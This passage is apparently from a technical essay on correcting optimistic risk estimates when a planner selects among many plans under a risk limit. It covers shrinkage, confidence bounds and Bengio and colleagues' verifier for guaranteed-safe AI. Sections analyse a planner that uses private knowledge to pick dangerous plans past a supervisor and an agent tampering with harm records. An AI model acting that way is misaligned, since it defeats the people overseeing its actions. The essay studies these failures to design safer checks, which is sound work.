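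Many statisticians find it odd that selection should need no further correction. In *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, Yekutieli (2008) quotes Dawid's 1994 argument that a posterior distribution already takes account of the data, so it is the same whether someone picked the quantity before or after looking at them. Yekutieli also describes Senn's example of a company that tests drug compounds. The compounds' true effects have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and the test errors have a variance of 4. The compound with the best result, y, has an expected true effect of y/5 whether it beat two rivals or two thousand, although y is usually larger when there are more rivals.

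The argument fails if D leaves out some of the tests. In another of Yekutieli's examples, students' abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the errors in their scores have the same standard deviation, and a college admits anyone who scores above 0. An admitted student with a score of 1 has an expected ability of 0.5. Yekutieli's contrasting case amounts to letting every student resit until they score above 0 and recording only that score. A student with a recorded score of 1 then has an expected ability of 0.10.

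*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for online experiments at Meta. Experimenters can launch whichever of many different changes tested well without an extra correction, but they need one if they test a single change repeatedly and count only the successful tests. A planner that reruns a plan's simulation until the result falls below the limit has the same problem, unless it records every run and the posterior accounts for them all.

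### How the correction can change the choice

A comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. Nine others each hold 45 coins, but their labels are off by the difference between two random numbers of up to 20, and the highest of these labels is 60. Someone who trusts the labels takes the box marked 60 and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

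The same can happen under a risk limit. Suppose the limit is 1 percent and two plans come from the risky population, where the median risk is 10 percent. Plan A has the higher reward and an estimated risk of 0.5 percent, and the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. Plan B has an estimated risk of 0.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Both plans pass on their raw estimates, so the planner chooses A. The posterior mean risks are about 2.9 percent for A and 0.9 percent for B, so only B passes after the correction, and the planner chooses it.

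If all the estimates are equally noisy and the plans come from one population, shrinkage keeps the plans in the same order and changes only the limit. In the risky population, with errors of 1, a posterior mean risk of 1 percent corresponds to a raw estimate of about 0.06 percent. Only about 0.01 percent of plans have an estimate that low, while 4.5 percent pass on raw estimates and 0.8 percent actually comply. Shrinkage therefore rejects most of the acceptable plans as well as the dangerous ones, and recovering the acceptable ones requires better estimates.

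### Wrong priors and wrong error models

In the safe population, where the median risk is 0.1 percent, the same calculation allows raw estimates of up to 5.9 percent, so the choice of prior changes the effective limit by a factor of about a hundred. A supervisor who mistakes a risky population for a safe one would do better not to shrink the estimates.

A prior can also have the right centre but too much spread. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* predicts that this will be the usual mistake, because people who know little tend to choose vague priors. If the true log-odds in the risky population have a standard deviation of 1 but the planner assumes 2, the planner will calculate a median risk of 1.6 percent for a plan estimated at 1 percent, when the correct figure is 3.2 percent. In Dawid's example in *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), the prior is centred on zero with standard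 deviation λ and the errors have standard deviation 1, so the posterior mean is λ²/(1 + λ²) times the estimate. This is half the estimate for λ = 1 and 99 percent of it for λ = 10, so a wide prior leaves almost no correction.

Yekutieli measured the effect in a simulation with 100,000 quantities, of which a standard test picked out 932 as interesting. With the correct prior, 95 percent intervals contained the true value for 95.3 percent of those 932. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely in advance, the figure was only 65.4 percent. Yet the flat-prior intervals contained the true value for 95.1 percent of all 100,000 quantities, so checking a random sample would not have revealed the problem.

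Mistakes in the likelihood can cause the same problem. Assuming errors are half their real size gives the raw estimate the same excessive weight as doubling the spread of the prior, because that weight depends only on the ratio of the prior's spread to the size of the errors. Underestimating the errors also makes the planner too sure of the result.

The right amount of shrinkage also depends on the shape of the errors. In the normal model, an estimate far from the average gets the same proportional discount as one nearby. Mudd and colleagues changed this so that very large effects in Meta's experiments would keep most of their size. If the noise and the true effects both have a typical size of 1, ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 10 into 5, while their method turns it into 9.6. The charity evaluator GiveWell argues for the opposite treatment of back-of-the-envelope estimates, because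 the further an estimate goes beyond what seems plausible, the more likely it is to be flawed and the less anyone can learn from it.

Both can be right. In a well-run experiment with many users, random errors largely average out, so a huge result more likely reflects a huge effect. A rough calculation can be wrong by almost any factor, and a world model that omits a type of accident is more like the rough calculation. In the earlier example, the plans had a median risk of 10 percent, and the model gave one plan in a thousand an estimated risk near zero regardless of the plan's true risk. Under a correct likelihood, an estimate near zero is almost certainly such a mistake, so the plan's median risk is 10 percent, as if nobody had tested it. The adjusted estimate would keep much of the apparent safety if the likelihood were normal.

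The proof also assumes that the planner computes the posterior means exactly. Approximation errors can bring back the optimizer's curse. If the errors are 10 percent and a million plans all have the same posterior risk, the lowest computed value will on average be about half the correct one. The planner can compute the leading candidates more precisely before choosing, or treat each computed value as another noisy estimate and shrink it again.

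### A planner that knows more than its supervisor

The proof applies only when the planner chooses using D alone. If the planner has information that is not in the supervisor's calculation, the planner's choice is evidence about the plan's risk that the posterior does not include.

Suppose that 95 percent of the plans with a given estimate and reward have a true risk of 0.1 percent and the other 5 percent have a true risk of 10 percent. The supervisor cannot tell the two kinds apart, so each plan has a posterior mean risk of about 0.6 percent and passes a limit of 1 percent. That figure is correct for a plan picked at random. But if the planner can recognise the dangerous plans and gains from choosing them, it will find at least one dangerous plan among a hundred candidates 99.4 percent of the time. The chosen plan's average risk is then 9.9 percent.

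A supervisor who understood the planner's knowledge and motives could account for how the plan was chosen and would also estimate its risk at 9.9 percent. A supervisor who is unsure of the motives can still have reason to reject the plan. Suppose the supervisor believes there is a 10 percent chance that the planner is seeking out dangerous plans, and that otherwise it picks at random. The chosen plan then has an expected risk of about 1.5 percent, which exceeds the limit. In this example, any suspicion above roughly 4 percent is enough to reject the plan.

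The supervisor now needs a prior for the planner as well as for the plans, which is difficult in practice. Where possible, it is simpler for the planner to disclose everything that influenced its choice, because D then contains all of that information and the original proof applies. Private information can also make the chosen plan safer than the posterior suggests, if the planner uses it to avoid danger.

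### Learning the base rate from other plans

Empirical Bayes methods estimate the prior from the data on many plans, so it doesn't have to come from intuition. The average of the estimates gives the population mean, and their variance is the variance of the true values plus the variance of the errors. If the estimated log-odds of several hundred plans have a variance of 2, and repeated tests of a single plan have a variance of 1, then the true log-odds have a variance of about 1, and each estimate should move halfway toward the mean.

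Geneticists do this when they estimate the effects of a great many genetic variants at once. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes a formula, due to Tweedie, that doesn't even require anyone to specify the prior. If the errors are normal with standard deviation 1, and f(z) is the density of all the estimates at z, then

expected true value given an estimate z = z + slope of log f at z.

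Where estimates are sparse, the slope points back toward where most of them lie. For a normal population, the formula gives the same weighted average as before. Unfortunately for a planner, the slope is hardest to measure at the lowest risk estimates, because the data are sparsest there.

Hierarchical models estimate several base rates at once. Each class of plans has its own average, and the class averages come from a shared distribution, so the estimate for a class with little data can draw on data from the others. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) describes a case where this would have helped. GiveWell had estimated how much insecticide resistance weakens mosquito nets by averaging noisy test results separately for each country. The estimated reduction was 59 percent for Chad and 14 percent for its neighbour Nigeria, a difference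 GiveWell considered implausible. It suggested pulling such figures toward a regional average.

Gelman, Rogard and Lu applied the approach to decision trees in their 2007 paper. Evaluating every branch can take too long, so an analyst may evaluate a random sample of branches and infer the value of the whole tree. According to the abstract that Gelman reprints in *The optimizer's curse*, they used simulations to study a hierarchical Bayesian model and the parametric bootstrap as alternatives to the naive, overoptimistic estimate. The parametric bootstrap simulates new data from a fitted model to show how the estimate behaves when the truth is known.

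Meta can learn a prior because it has a long record of past experiments with measured effects. Rare harms provide much less to learn from. If a thousand past plans each had a true risk of 0.3 percent and each ran once, there would be a 5 percent chance of no harm. And if every plan runs only once, the number of harms can be used to estimate the average risk but not how much the risks differ, and shrinkage depends on both. If every plan has a risk of 0.1 percent, the pattern of harms is the same as if 99 percent of plans are safe and 1 percent have a risk of 10 percent.

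Simulating each plan many times does not separate structural error from real differences between plans, because a plan's structural error is the same in every run. Suppose the true log-odds and the structural errors are independent, each with a variance of 1, and there are enough runs to make the sampling error negligible. Empirical Bayes will then count the whole variance of 2 as real differences and leave the estimates almost unchanged, when it should move them halfway toward the base rate.

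A learned prior also applies only to plans similar to the ones it was learned from. Mudd and colleagues note that effects may differ between product areas and groups of users. A planner that searches for unusual ways to earn reward will tend to find plans with few precedents, and someone then has to judge which old plans are comparable. In Kettunen and Salo's example, 92 percent of the depression drug's corrected value came from such a judgment.

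### The dispute over wrong-way reductions

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former research analyst at GiveWell, disputes this in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). A wrong-way reduction, a term Smith takes from David Chapman, replaces a hard problem with a seemingly simple solution that turns out to be more problematic, often because it needs something people don't usually have. The Bayesian solution needs a well-founded prior, which people usually lack. Smith accepts that the remedy may be excellent for an organization with plenty of data on its estimates and the measured results. Most charitable programmes have no such data, and some causes donors consider have no precedent.

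People then make up a prior, and Smith doubts that the resulting numbers mean much. Smith suggests that if atheists were asked for the probability that an all-powerful god exists, some would answer 10 percent, others 1 percent and others 0.001 percent. These answers are all low, but the highest is ten thousand times the lowest. Treating every possibility as equally likely is no better in general, since ignorance is not a probability distribution. Smith recommends looking for options that do well under several different models, testing models where feedback is available, and learning more about the subject.

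The objection is particularly strong for risk limits. Suppose three analysts hold priors with medians of 10, 1 and 0.001 percent for the risk of a new kind of plan, each with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A test then gives them all the same estimate of 0.1 percent, with a standard error of 2 in log-odds. Their posterior medians are 4.2, 0.63 and 0.0025 percent. With a limit of 1 percent, the first analyst rejects the plan and the others accept it, and the test has hardly influenced the outcome.

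Bayesians replied when Smith posted *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) to the Effective Altruism Forum. One commenter argued that every way of choosing has its own version of the curse. For example, someone who favours options that look good under many models will tend to pick those that too many models happen to overrate. The commenter added that nobody can decide how much to discount an estimate without using probabilities at least implicitly, and that Bayesian theory already distinguishes a poorly supported estimate of 2 percent from a well-supported one, because new evidence changes the poorly supported one more. The commenter considered Smith's recommendations sensible and entirely compatible with Bayesian reasoning.

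Another commenter answered that Smith and Winkler's result describes what the planner expects and holds for any prior, so it cannot show that the prior matches the world. The commenter's example was a set of fair coins, judged by someone who does not know they are fair and uses a uniform prior on the chance of heads. A coin that lands heads ten times out of ten gets a posterior mean of 11/12, or about 92 percent. Among a thousand fair coins flipped ten times each, there is a 62 percent chance that at least one does this. The example then adds one coin that really is biased toward heads but has a record that puts its estimate below 92 percent. With more than 9,360 coins, the Bayesian will pick the biased coin less often than someone choosing at random.

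Empirical Bayes handles this example well. The results of a thousand fair coins vary only as much as chance predicts, which shows that the coins hardly differ, so the method lowers the estimate for the lucky coin to about one half. But it can do this only because the results of all the coins are known. For rare harms and new kinds of plan, there may be no comparable record, and in those cases the sceptics are right that shrinking the estimates mostly replaces the original problem with the problem of choosing a prior.

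Their argument is weaker if the alternative is to use the raw estimate. Applying a limit to a raw estimate gives the same result as assuming a nearly flat prior and small errors, which is far too permissive in a risky population of plans. A supervisor can instead withhold approval until more is known, or require the plan to pass under every prior that seems reasonable. A cautious Bayesian bound makes the second option precise.

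GiveWell's practice is somewhere in between, adjusting individual inputs by judgment, without a formal prior. A study found that treating children for parasitic worms raised their adult income by 10 percent, and GiveWell counts only 13 percent of that effect, partly because it seems implausibly large and no other study has replicated it. GiveWell thinks such adjustments mostly protect it from the optimizer's curse, but acknowledges that it cannot check them because it rarely observes the true values. It rejected Noah Haber's proposal to rank programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of their estimated cost-effectiveness, because this would discount the same uncertainty twice. Discounting twice can send a charity's money to the wrong programme. Under a risk limit, it gives up some reward but errs on the side of safety, so GiveWell's objection is weaker there.

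### Average risk and the single plan

Even when every premise holds, shrinking the estimates controls only the average risk over the plans and data sets that the prior describes. A plan with a 91 percent chance of being harmless and a 9 percent chance of having a true risk of 10 percent has a posterior mean risk of 0.9 percent. All such plans pass a limit of 1 percent, although about one in eleven has a true risk ten times the limit. A supervisor who cares about violations can instead apply the limit to the posterior probability that a plan's risk exceeds 1 percent, and the same proof shows that this probability is correct on average.

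Shrinkage also doesn't protect against a particular dangerous plan. Suppose a plan in the safe population, where the median risk is 0.1 percent, has a true risk of 5 percent, and its estimate has a standard error of 1 in log-odds. The raw estimate would pass a limit of 1 percent about 5 percent of the time. The shrunken estimate would pass 57 percent of the time, because shrinkage pulls it toward the low risk of the other plans. The average risk stays within the limit because only about one plan in 27,000 in this population is that dangerous. Limiting the chance of approving that plan requires a bound that holds whatever the plan's true risk is and doesn't rely on the population it came from.

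## Upper bounds that hold for every candidate

An upper confidence bound is a figure calculated from data so that it is at least as high as a plan's true risk with a stated probability, usually 95 percent. That probability refers to repeated estimates of the same fixed risk, so the bound needs no prior and no comparable plans. If the errors are normal in log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent bound is the estimate plus 1.64 on the log-odds scale. If a supervisor requires this bound to be within the 1 percent limit, the plan with a true risk of 5 percent passes about once in 2,000 tries. It passed 5 percent of the time on its raw estimate and 57 percent of the time on its shrunken one.

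### Why one bound per plan is not enough

That figure applies to a plan the planner picked before looking at the data. Suppose the planner instead calculates a separate 95 percent bound for each of a hundred plans with independent errors. On average five of the bounds will be too low, and the chance that at least one is too low is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. If all hundred plans have a true risk just above the limit, a plan passes only if its bound is too low. The planner will almost always find a plan to approve, and that plan will break the limit. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review, describes the same failure for the highest of several estimates, where the usual interval contains the true value less often than stated.

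A simultaneous bound repairs this by requiring all the bounds to hold together with a probability of at least 95 percent. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, put the argument in one line, which for risks reads

P(chosen plan's bound is too low) ≤ P(at least one bound is too low) ≤ 5%.

The middle term does not depend on how the planner chooses, so the guarantee holds whether the planner maximizes reward, minimizes estimated risk or uses private knowledge of where the estimates are wrong. Shrinkage gives no such guarantee against a planner with that knowledge. The earlier worst-case figure for portfolios is also a simultaneous bound, and it covers infinitely many portfolios.

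### The union bound

The simplest simultaneous bound, called the union bound or Bonferroni correction, uses the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each of n bounds fails with probability α/n, then the probability that at least one fails is at most n × α/n = α. This holds however the errors of different plans are related, because overlap between failures only lowers the probability that at least one occurs.

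The correction is cheap if the errors are normal. The chance that a normal error is more than z standard deviations below zero is at most exp(−z²/2). Setting this equal to α/n shows that the margin above the estimate never needs to exceed

e·√(2 ln(n/α)),

where e is the standard deviation of the errors. The number of plans appears only inside a logarithm. The table gives exact margins for 95 percent confidence, and the estimated risk that a plan needs to pass a limit of 1 percent when e is 1 in log-odds.

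| Number of plans | Margin, in standard deviations | Highest estimated risk that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 0.19% |
| 100 | 3.29 | 0.038% |
| 10,000 | 4.42 | 0.012% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.33 | 0.0049% |

Heavy-tailed errors require a much wider margin when there are many plans. If the probability of an error larger than x falls as 1/x³, the margin grows with the cube root of the number of plans, so a million plans need a margin about a hundred times as wide as one plan does.

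If the planner evaluates every plan on one fixed data set, n must include every plan it could have reached, not just those it looked at. Fifty yes-or-no choices give about 10¹⁵ possible plans, which require a margin of 8.3 standard deviations even with normal errors. If the planner instead runs new simulations for each plan it considers, it needs to count only the plans it tests. It can allow the first plan's bound a failure probability of α/2, the second α/6 and the j-th α/(j(j+1)). These probabilities add up to at most α however long the search runs.

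A 95 percent confidence level also gives weak protection when the limit on harm is strict. If the bound fails 5 percent of the time and nothing is known about the plan in those cases, the overall probability of harm could be as high as 5 percent plus the limit. To keep that probability within twice the limit, α, the probability that the bound fails, must be no larger than the limit itself. Such a small α is practical because the bound depends on it only through a logarithm.

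### Budget overruns with seventeen strategies

Minkyoung Kim and Beakcheol Jang use the union bound in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*. A strategy is a rule for repeated interventions, such as when to treat a patient or overhaul an engine, and its total cost is uncertain. The naive selection rule requires only that the estimated mean cost be within the budget. The chance-constrained selection rule requires that the cost exceed the budget in at most a given fraction of samples, such as 20 percent.

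The two rules differ even with perfect information. Suppose a strategy has two stages, each of which causes 0 or 1 unit of harm with equal probability, and the limit is 1. The mean total is 1 however the stages are related. If they are independent, the total exceeds the limit a quarter of the time, but if both always cause the same amount of harm, it does so half the time.

Kim and Jang then bound the error in the sampled fraction. With N independent samples of a strategy's cost, the fraction is off by more than δ with probability at most 2·exp(−2Nδ²). The union bound multiplies this by the number of strategies, n. Setting the result equal to α gives the slack that covers all strategies at once:

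δ = √( ln(2n/α) / (2N) ).

Their one data set with real outcomes comes from a trial of an app that helps people drink less, with 349 participants and 17 candidate policies for sending notifications. At 95 percent confidence the slack is about 10 percentage points, so a policy that passes a nominal limit of 20 percent may have a true overrun probability of up to about 30 percent. Most of the slack comes from the small number of participants, since it would still be 7 points with a single policy and only 14 with 10,000.

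They tested the rules in four other settings where they could calculate the true costs: sepsis treatment, tumour growth, intensive care and engine maintenance. They added random errors of 15 percent to the estimates and set the limit at 20 percent. The naive rule recommended strategies whose true mean cost exceeded the budget 5 to 15 percent of the time, compared with at most 0.2 percent for the chance-constrained rule. In the sepsis simulation, the naive rule went over budget more often with 21 candidate strategies (8.0 percent) than with seven (4.6 percent).

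This comparison favors the chance-constrained rule, because a strategy that rarely exceeds the budget usually has a mean cost well below it. A fairer check compares the true probability of an overrun with the limit. That probability exceeded the nominal limit in up to 48 percent of individual recommendations, but it exceeded the limit plus the slack in at most 0.4 percent, where the theory allows 5 percent. The nominal limit therefore gave little assurance about a particular recommendation, but the simultaneous bound held more often than the theory guarantees.

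Kim and Jang also deliberately set the cost estimates too low. In the sepsis simulation, the chance-constrained rule never recommended a strategy with a mean cost over budget when the estimates were 10 percent too low. It did so 0.7 percent of the time when they were 30 percent too low, 9 percent at 40 percent and 33 percent at 50 percent. With estimates 30 percent too low, the naive rule did so 87 times as often. The chance-constrained rule exceeded the budget more often in the intensive-care setting, 6.6 percent of the time when estimates were 30 percent too low.

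A model with a small average bias can still make much larger errors on individual strategies. In the intensive-care setting, one learned model underestimated costs by only 5 percent on average, but its errors ranged from 28 percent too low to 79 percent too high. The chance-constrained rule then recommended strategies over budget 12 to 15 percent of the time, and the true overrun probability reached 32 percent. It stayed under the 33 percent ceiling only by luck, since the model's errors exceeded the slack for 16 of the 25 strategies. The union bound does not account for these errors, because they were structural and it covers only sampling error.

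### Bounds for rare harms

The formula for δ gives the same slack whether an event happens in half of runs or once in a hundred thousand, so it is nearly useless for strict limits. Suppose 17 plans must meet a limit of 0.1 percent, and a plan with an estimated risk of 0.05 percent should pass. The slack can then be at most 0.05 percentage points, which requires ln(680)/(2 × 0.0005²), or about 13 million, runs for each plan.

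Rare events scatter much less than the formula assumes. The standard deviation of a single run's outcome is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 for a risk of one half but only 0.022 for a risk of 0.05 percent. An exact binomial bound takes advantage of this. If a plan causes k harms in N runs, the bound is the risk at which k or fewer harms would have a probability of only α/n. For a plan with no harms, that is approximately

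ln(n/α) / N.

With 17 plans and 95 percent confidence, about 5,800 runs of a plan without harm are enough to certify that its risk is below 0.1 percent. But a plan with a true risk of 0.05 percent would complete that many runs without harm only about 5 percent of the time. With 28,000 runs, a plan can cause up to 14 harms and still pass, and this plan would pass 57 percent of the time. The general formula requires about 470 times as many runs as this larger test.

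The number of runs needed also grows slowly as the guarantee becomes stricter. Covering a million plans instead of 17 raises it from 28,000 per plan to about 96,000. With 17 plans, lowering α from 5 percent to 0.1 percent raises it to about 52,000 per plan. This keeps the overall probability of harm below 0.2 percent. These figures account only for sampling error.

### Corrections that reuse the data

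The union bound corrects for every plan as if it had a serious chance of being selected, even if most were unlikely to be. Several newer methods reduce the correction by using the same data that selected the plan to estimate how close the others came to being selected.

Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2018), in *Inference on Winners*, start from the distribution of the winner's estimate given that it won. When the plan with the lowest estimated risk wins and the errors are independent and normal, this is a normal distribution cut off above at the runner-up's estimate. The corrected bound is the true risk that would put the observed estimate at the 5th percentile of that distribution. If the runner-up's estimate is two standard deviations higher than the winner's, the bound is 1.9 standard deviations above the winner's estimate, close to the usual 1.64. If the runner-up's is one standard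 deviation higher, the bound is 3.2 above, and if it is a tenth higher, the bound is 30 above, which is useless.

This bound holds separately for each plan that might have won, which is a stronger guarantee than most planners need. Andrews et al. therefore recommend a hybrid method as the default. It calculates a very cautious simultaneous interval, then applies the conditional correction within it, so the result is never wider than the cautious interval. However, the hybrid's guarantee holds only on average over the possible winners.

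Their main example is JOBSTART, an American job-training programme tested at 13 sites in the 1980s. Only the San Jose site had a large effect, raising earnings by more than $6,500 in the third and fourth years. When 12 other sites tried to copy it, earnings fell by an estimated $1,135. The winner's curse cannot explain this failure, because San Jose was so far ahead in the actual data that both corrections changed its estimate by at most $3. The simple simultaneous interval was 47 percent wider than the ordinary one and would have left the role of selection less clear. In simulations that resembled JOBSTART, however, ordinary 95 percent intervals covered the winning site's true effect less than 82 percent of the time.

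In another example, where the candidates were closer together, Andrews and colleagues looked at which neighbourhoods in 50 American urban areas gave poor children the best prospects. The ordinary estimates put the selected neighbourhoods 12.3 percentile points of adult income ahead of the usual ones, while the hybrid estimates put them 10.3 points ahead. The average interval was 1.1 points wide without correction, 3.6 with the hybrid method and 21.5 with the fully conditional method. Empirical Bayes intervals based on a normal prior did badly in simulations of this case, with coverage ranging from 1 percent to just over 80 percent, depending on the area.

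These methods need estimates that are approximately normal with known variances, so they cannot be used when the data are counts of only a few harms. They also assume that the winner is the candidate with the highest score on a single scale. Andrews and his co-authors say that the methods do not naturally fit the problem of choosing the site with the best earnings effect among those that meet a second requirement, which has the same form as choosing a plan under a risk limit.

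In the simplest case, with known rewards and independent errors, the correction can be adapted by cutting off the distribution at the limit instead of at the runner-up. A plan whose estimate is 1.96 standard deviations below the limit then has a corrected bound exactly at the limit. However, a planner cannot use this as its new rule for passing plans, because the cut-off would then move down by 1.96 standard deviations and a plan that barely passed would again need an enormous correction. Andrews and his co-authors warn more generally that anyone who changes the choice after seeing corrected estimates has to correct again. A simultaneous bound does not need this second correction, because it already covers every possible choice.

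In *Locally Simultaneous Inference*, Zrnic and Fithian (2022) keep this advantage while correcting for fewer candidates. They use a small part of the permitted failure probability to identify the options that could plausibly have been selected, and apply a simultaneous correction only to those. The method also works when every option past a threshold is selected, which suits a risk limit. In an example with 1,000 points in a time series, it made the interval about a third narrower.

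Their 2024 method, the zoom correction, needs no such split and gives nearly the ordinary interval when one candidate is far ahead. It also works when the estimates depend on one another in unknown ways. But with a hundred plans and 95 percent confidence, the margin it adds in case the winner's risk was underestimated is smaller than the union bound's only if the worst plan is at least 14 standard deviations behind the best. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, the worst plan's estimated risk must be about a million times the best plan's. If the standard deviation is 0.25, about 32 times is enough. The method therefore helps most when the estimates are already good, and little when many plans have estimates close together just below the limit.

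A planner can also reduce the correction by adding some randomness to its choice. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports shorter intervals than existing methods with almost the same quality of selection. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that choosing by uncorrected estimates consistently loses the least from wrong choices, but this offers little reassurance when plans must meet a risk limit.

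### A bound from a cautious theory

All these bounds allow for a separate error in each plan's estimate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead consider uncertainty about which theory of the world is true. They intend their bound to be used in guaranteed-safe AI, as a verifier that checks each action before an agent takes it.

The verifier has a list of theories, each with a posterior probability w and a probability of harm h(x) for every plan x. Averaging h(x) over the theories, weighted by w, gives the posterior mean risk. Bengio and his co-authors look for a plausible theory that predicts a high probability of harm. They choose the one with the highest product w·h(x) and use its h(x) as the bound.

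The proof is short. Let T be the true theory and C the cautious one chosen for plan x. If T has the highest posterior of all the theories, then

w(T)·h(C, x) ≥ w(C)·h(C, x) ≥ w(T)·h(T, x).

The first inequality holds because w(T) is at least as large as w(C), and the second because C has the highest product. Dividing by w(T) shows that the cautious theory's probability of harm is at least as high as the true probability.

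The condition that T has the highest posterior does not depend on the plan x. When it holds, the bound holds for every plan at once, so a planner can search even infinitely many plans without weakening it. A union bound weakens with each additional plan, but this bound can fail only if another theory is ranked above T.

If the true theory does not yet have the highest posterior, the bound can be too low. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 30 percent and gives a plan a 10 percent risk, while a rival has a posterior of 70 percent and gives it a 5 percent risk. The rival has the higher product of posterior and risk, so the bound is 5 percent. A planner can then look for plans whose risk the leading theory underestimates.

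With independent observations from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable, provided that its prior probability is above zero and the theories make different predictions. The theorem does not specify how long this takes. Suppose the true theory gives harm a probability of 1 percent per trial, a rival gives it 0.1 percent, and they agree on everything else. If the rival starts out a hundred times as probable, the true theory needs about 330 trials on average to become equally probable, and about three of those will end in harm. If both probabilities of harm are ten times smaller, it takes ten times as many trials. For severe harms, the theories would have to differ in a prediction about something harmless that observers can check.

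The bound can also be very cautious. Suppose three theories have posteriors of 90, 9 and 1 percent and give a plan risks of 0.1, 2 and 50 percent. The posterior mean risk is 0.77 percent, which is below a limit of 1 percent. The third theory has the highest product of posterior and risk, so the bound is 50 percent.

### Data that depend on earlier choices

An agent's observations are usually not independent draws from a fixed distribution, because its actions affect what it sees next. The true theory may then never become the most probable one. But Bengio and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 10 percent, there is at most a 5 percent chance that its posterior ever falls below 0.5 percent.

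This holds because one divided by the true theory's posterior does not increase on average from one observation to the next. A nonnegative quantity with this property has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

This leads to a second bound, which is the highest probability of harm under any theory the verifier keeps. The verifier ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. With that same probability, the bound holds for every plan at every moment, so a planner cannot break it by waiting for a favourable posterior either.

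However, α may have to be tiny. With 1,024 equally likely theories and δ at 5 percent, α has to be below about one in 20,000. The verifier then has to account for any theory with a posterior of at least one in 20,000, however alarming it is.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and his co-authors tested both bounds on a gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones. A single hidden list of the same kind determines how much each arm pays on average, and the 1,024 possible hidden lists are the theories. Payouts also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 1. If a payout exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is the average payout that the best arm typically has. Pulling an arm with exactly that average causes an explosion half the time, so the most profitable arms are the most dangerous.

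The agent plays up to 25 rounds and favours arms with high expected payouts. Before each round, a guardrail forbids every arm whose estimated probability of explosion exceeds a limit, and the game ends if it forbids them all. The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail.

A guardrail based on the true theory almost eliminated explosions at strict limits, but explosions were common at a limit of 10 percent. Even without estimation error, 25 rounds at a risk of 10 percent each add up to a 93 percent chance of an explosion. The guardrail based on the posterior mean prevented all explosions at strict limits. At looser limits it allowed many explosions and generally earned less than the guardrail based on the true theory.

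The second bound's results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at loose limits. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the posterior mean, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The first bound, whose assumptions do not hold in this game, was about as cautious as the second with a low α. Neither bound clearly improved on the posterior mean in this experiment, where the prior was correct and the agent's choices used the same posterior as the guardrail. Selection does not bias posterior means under those conditions, so a test with a wrong prior or an informed planner would have been more revealing.

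The bound's overall accuracy can mislead. With 1,024 theories, the guarantee is empty once α exceeds about 0.001, but the bound was at or above the true risk much more often than guaranteed. For arms with a true risk of 50 percent, however, the bound was usually too low when α was large. The good overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, and a planner seeking high payouts would prefer the more dangerous ones.

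### Missing theories and approximate posteriors

Both bounds require the true theory to be on the list. Bengio and his co-authors show what can happen otherwise, using a fair coin and two theories that are wrong in opposite directions, such as a 60 percent and a 40 percent chance of heads. The posterior never settles, and each theory's probability repeatedly comes close to 1. A more worrying case for safety is a type of accident that no theory on the list includes, because even the most cautious theory then leaves it out.

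The true theory also has to describe harm itself, not just the records of harm. If an agent could tamper with the records, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" are different theories, but they agree until the first act of tampering, so the second bound can keep both on its list until that point. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt, but if an attempt succeeded, the data would then favour the wrong theory.

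In practice, a neural network would have to approximate the posteriors and search for the most alarming theory. Bengio and his co-authors list this as an open problem, and ask how to stop an agent from learning to find loopholes in the risk estimate. As with posterior means, approximation errors bring back the optimizer's curse. An incomplete search makes this worse, because if the verifier overlooks the most alarming theory in its set, the second bound can only be too low.

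### How many useful plans the bounds reject

The two populations from earlier give an idea of how large this drawback is. In both, the limit is 1 percent, and the true log-odds and the errors each have a standard deviation of 1.

| Share of plans | Median risk 0.1% | Median risk 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True risk within the limit | 99% | 0.8% |
| Pass on raw estimate | 95% | 4.5% |
| Pass on posterior mean | 99.8% | 0.01% |
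| Pass on simultaneous bound for 100 plans | 24% | 0.003% |

In the safe population, the simultaneous bound rejects three quarters of the plans, nearly all of them acceptable. The planner needs only one plan, so it loses less reward than this rejection rate might suggest. If rewards are normally distributed and unrelated to risk, the best of 24 plans is only about half a standard deviation worse than the best of 99. The loss is larger if the plans with the best rewards also tend to be riskier. In the risky population, a planner with a hundred candidates will almost always have none that pass. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens if the planner does nothing.

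Kim and Jang's results show a similar range. In the sepsis simulation, the chance-constrained rule's survival rate was on average 17 percentage points below the best possible within the budget, compared with 2.5 for the naive rule. Most of that gap arose because the rule limits overruns instead of mean cost, since the gap was still 14 points with perfect estimates. In the app trial, the rule's estimated benefit was only about 1 percent lower than the naive rule's.

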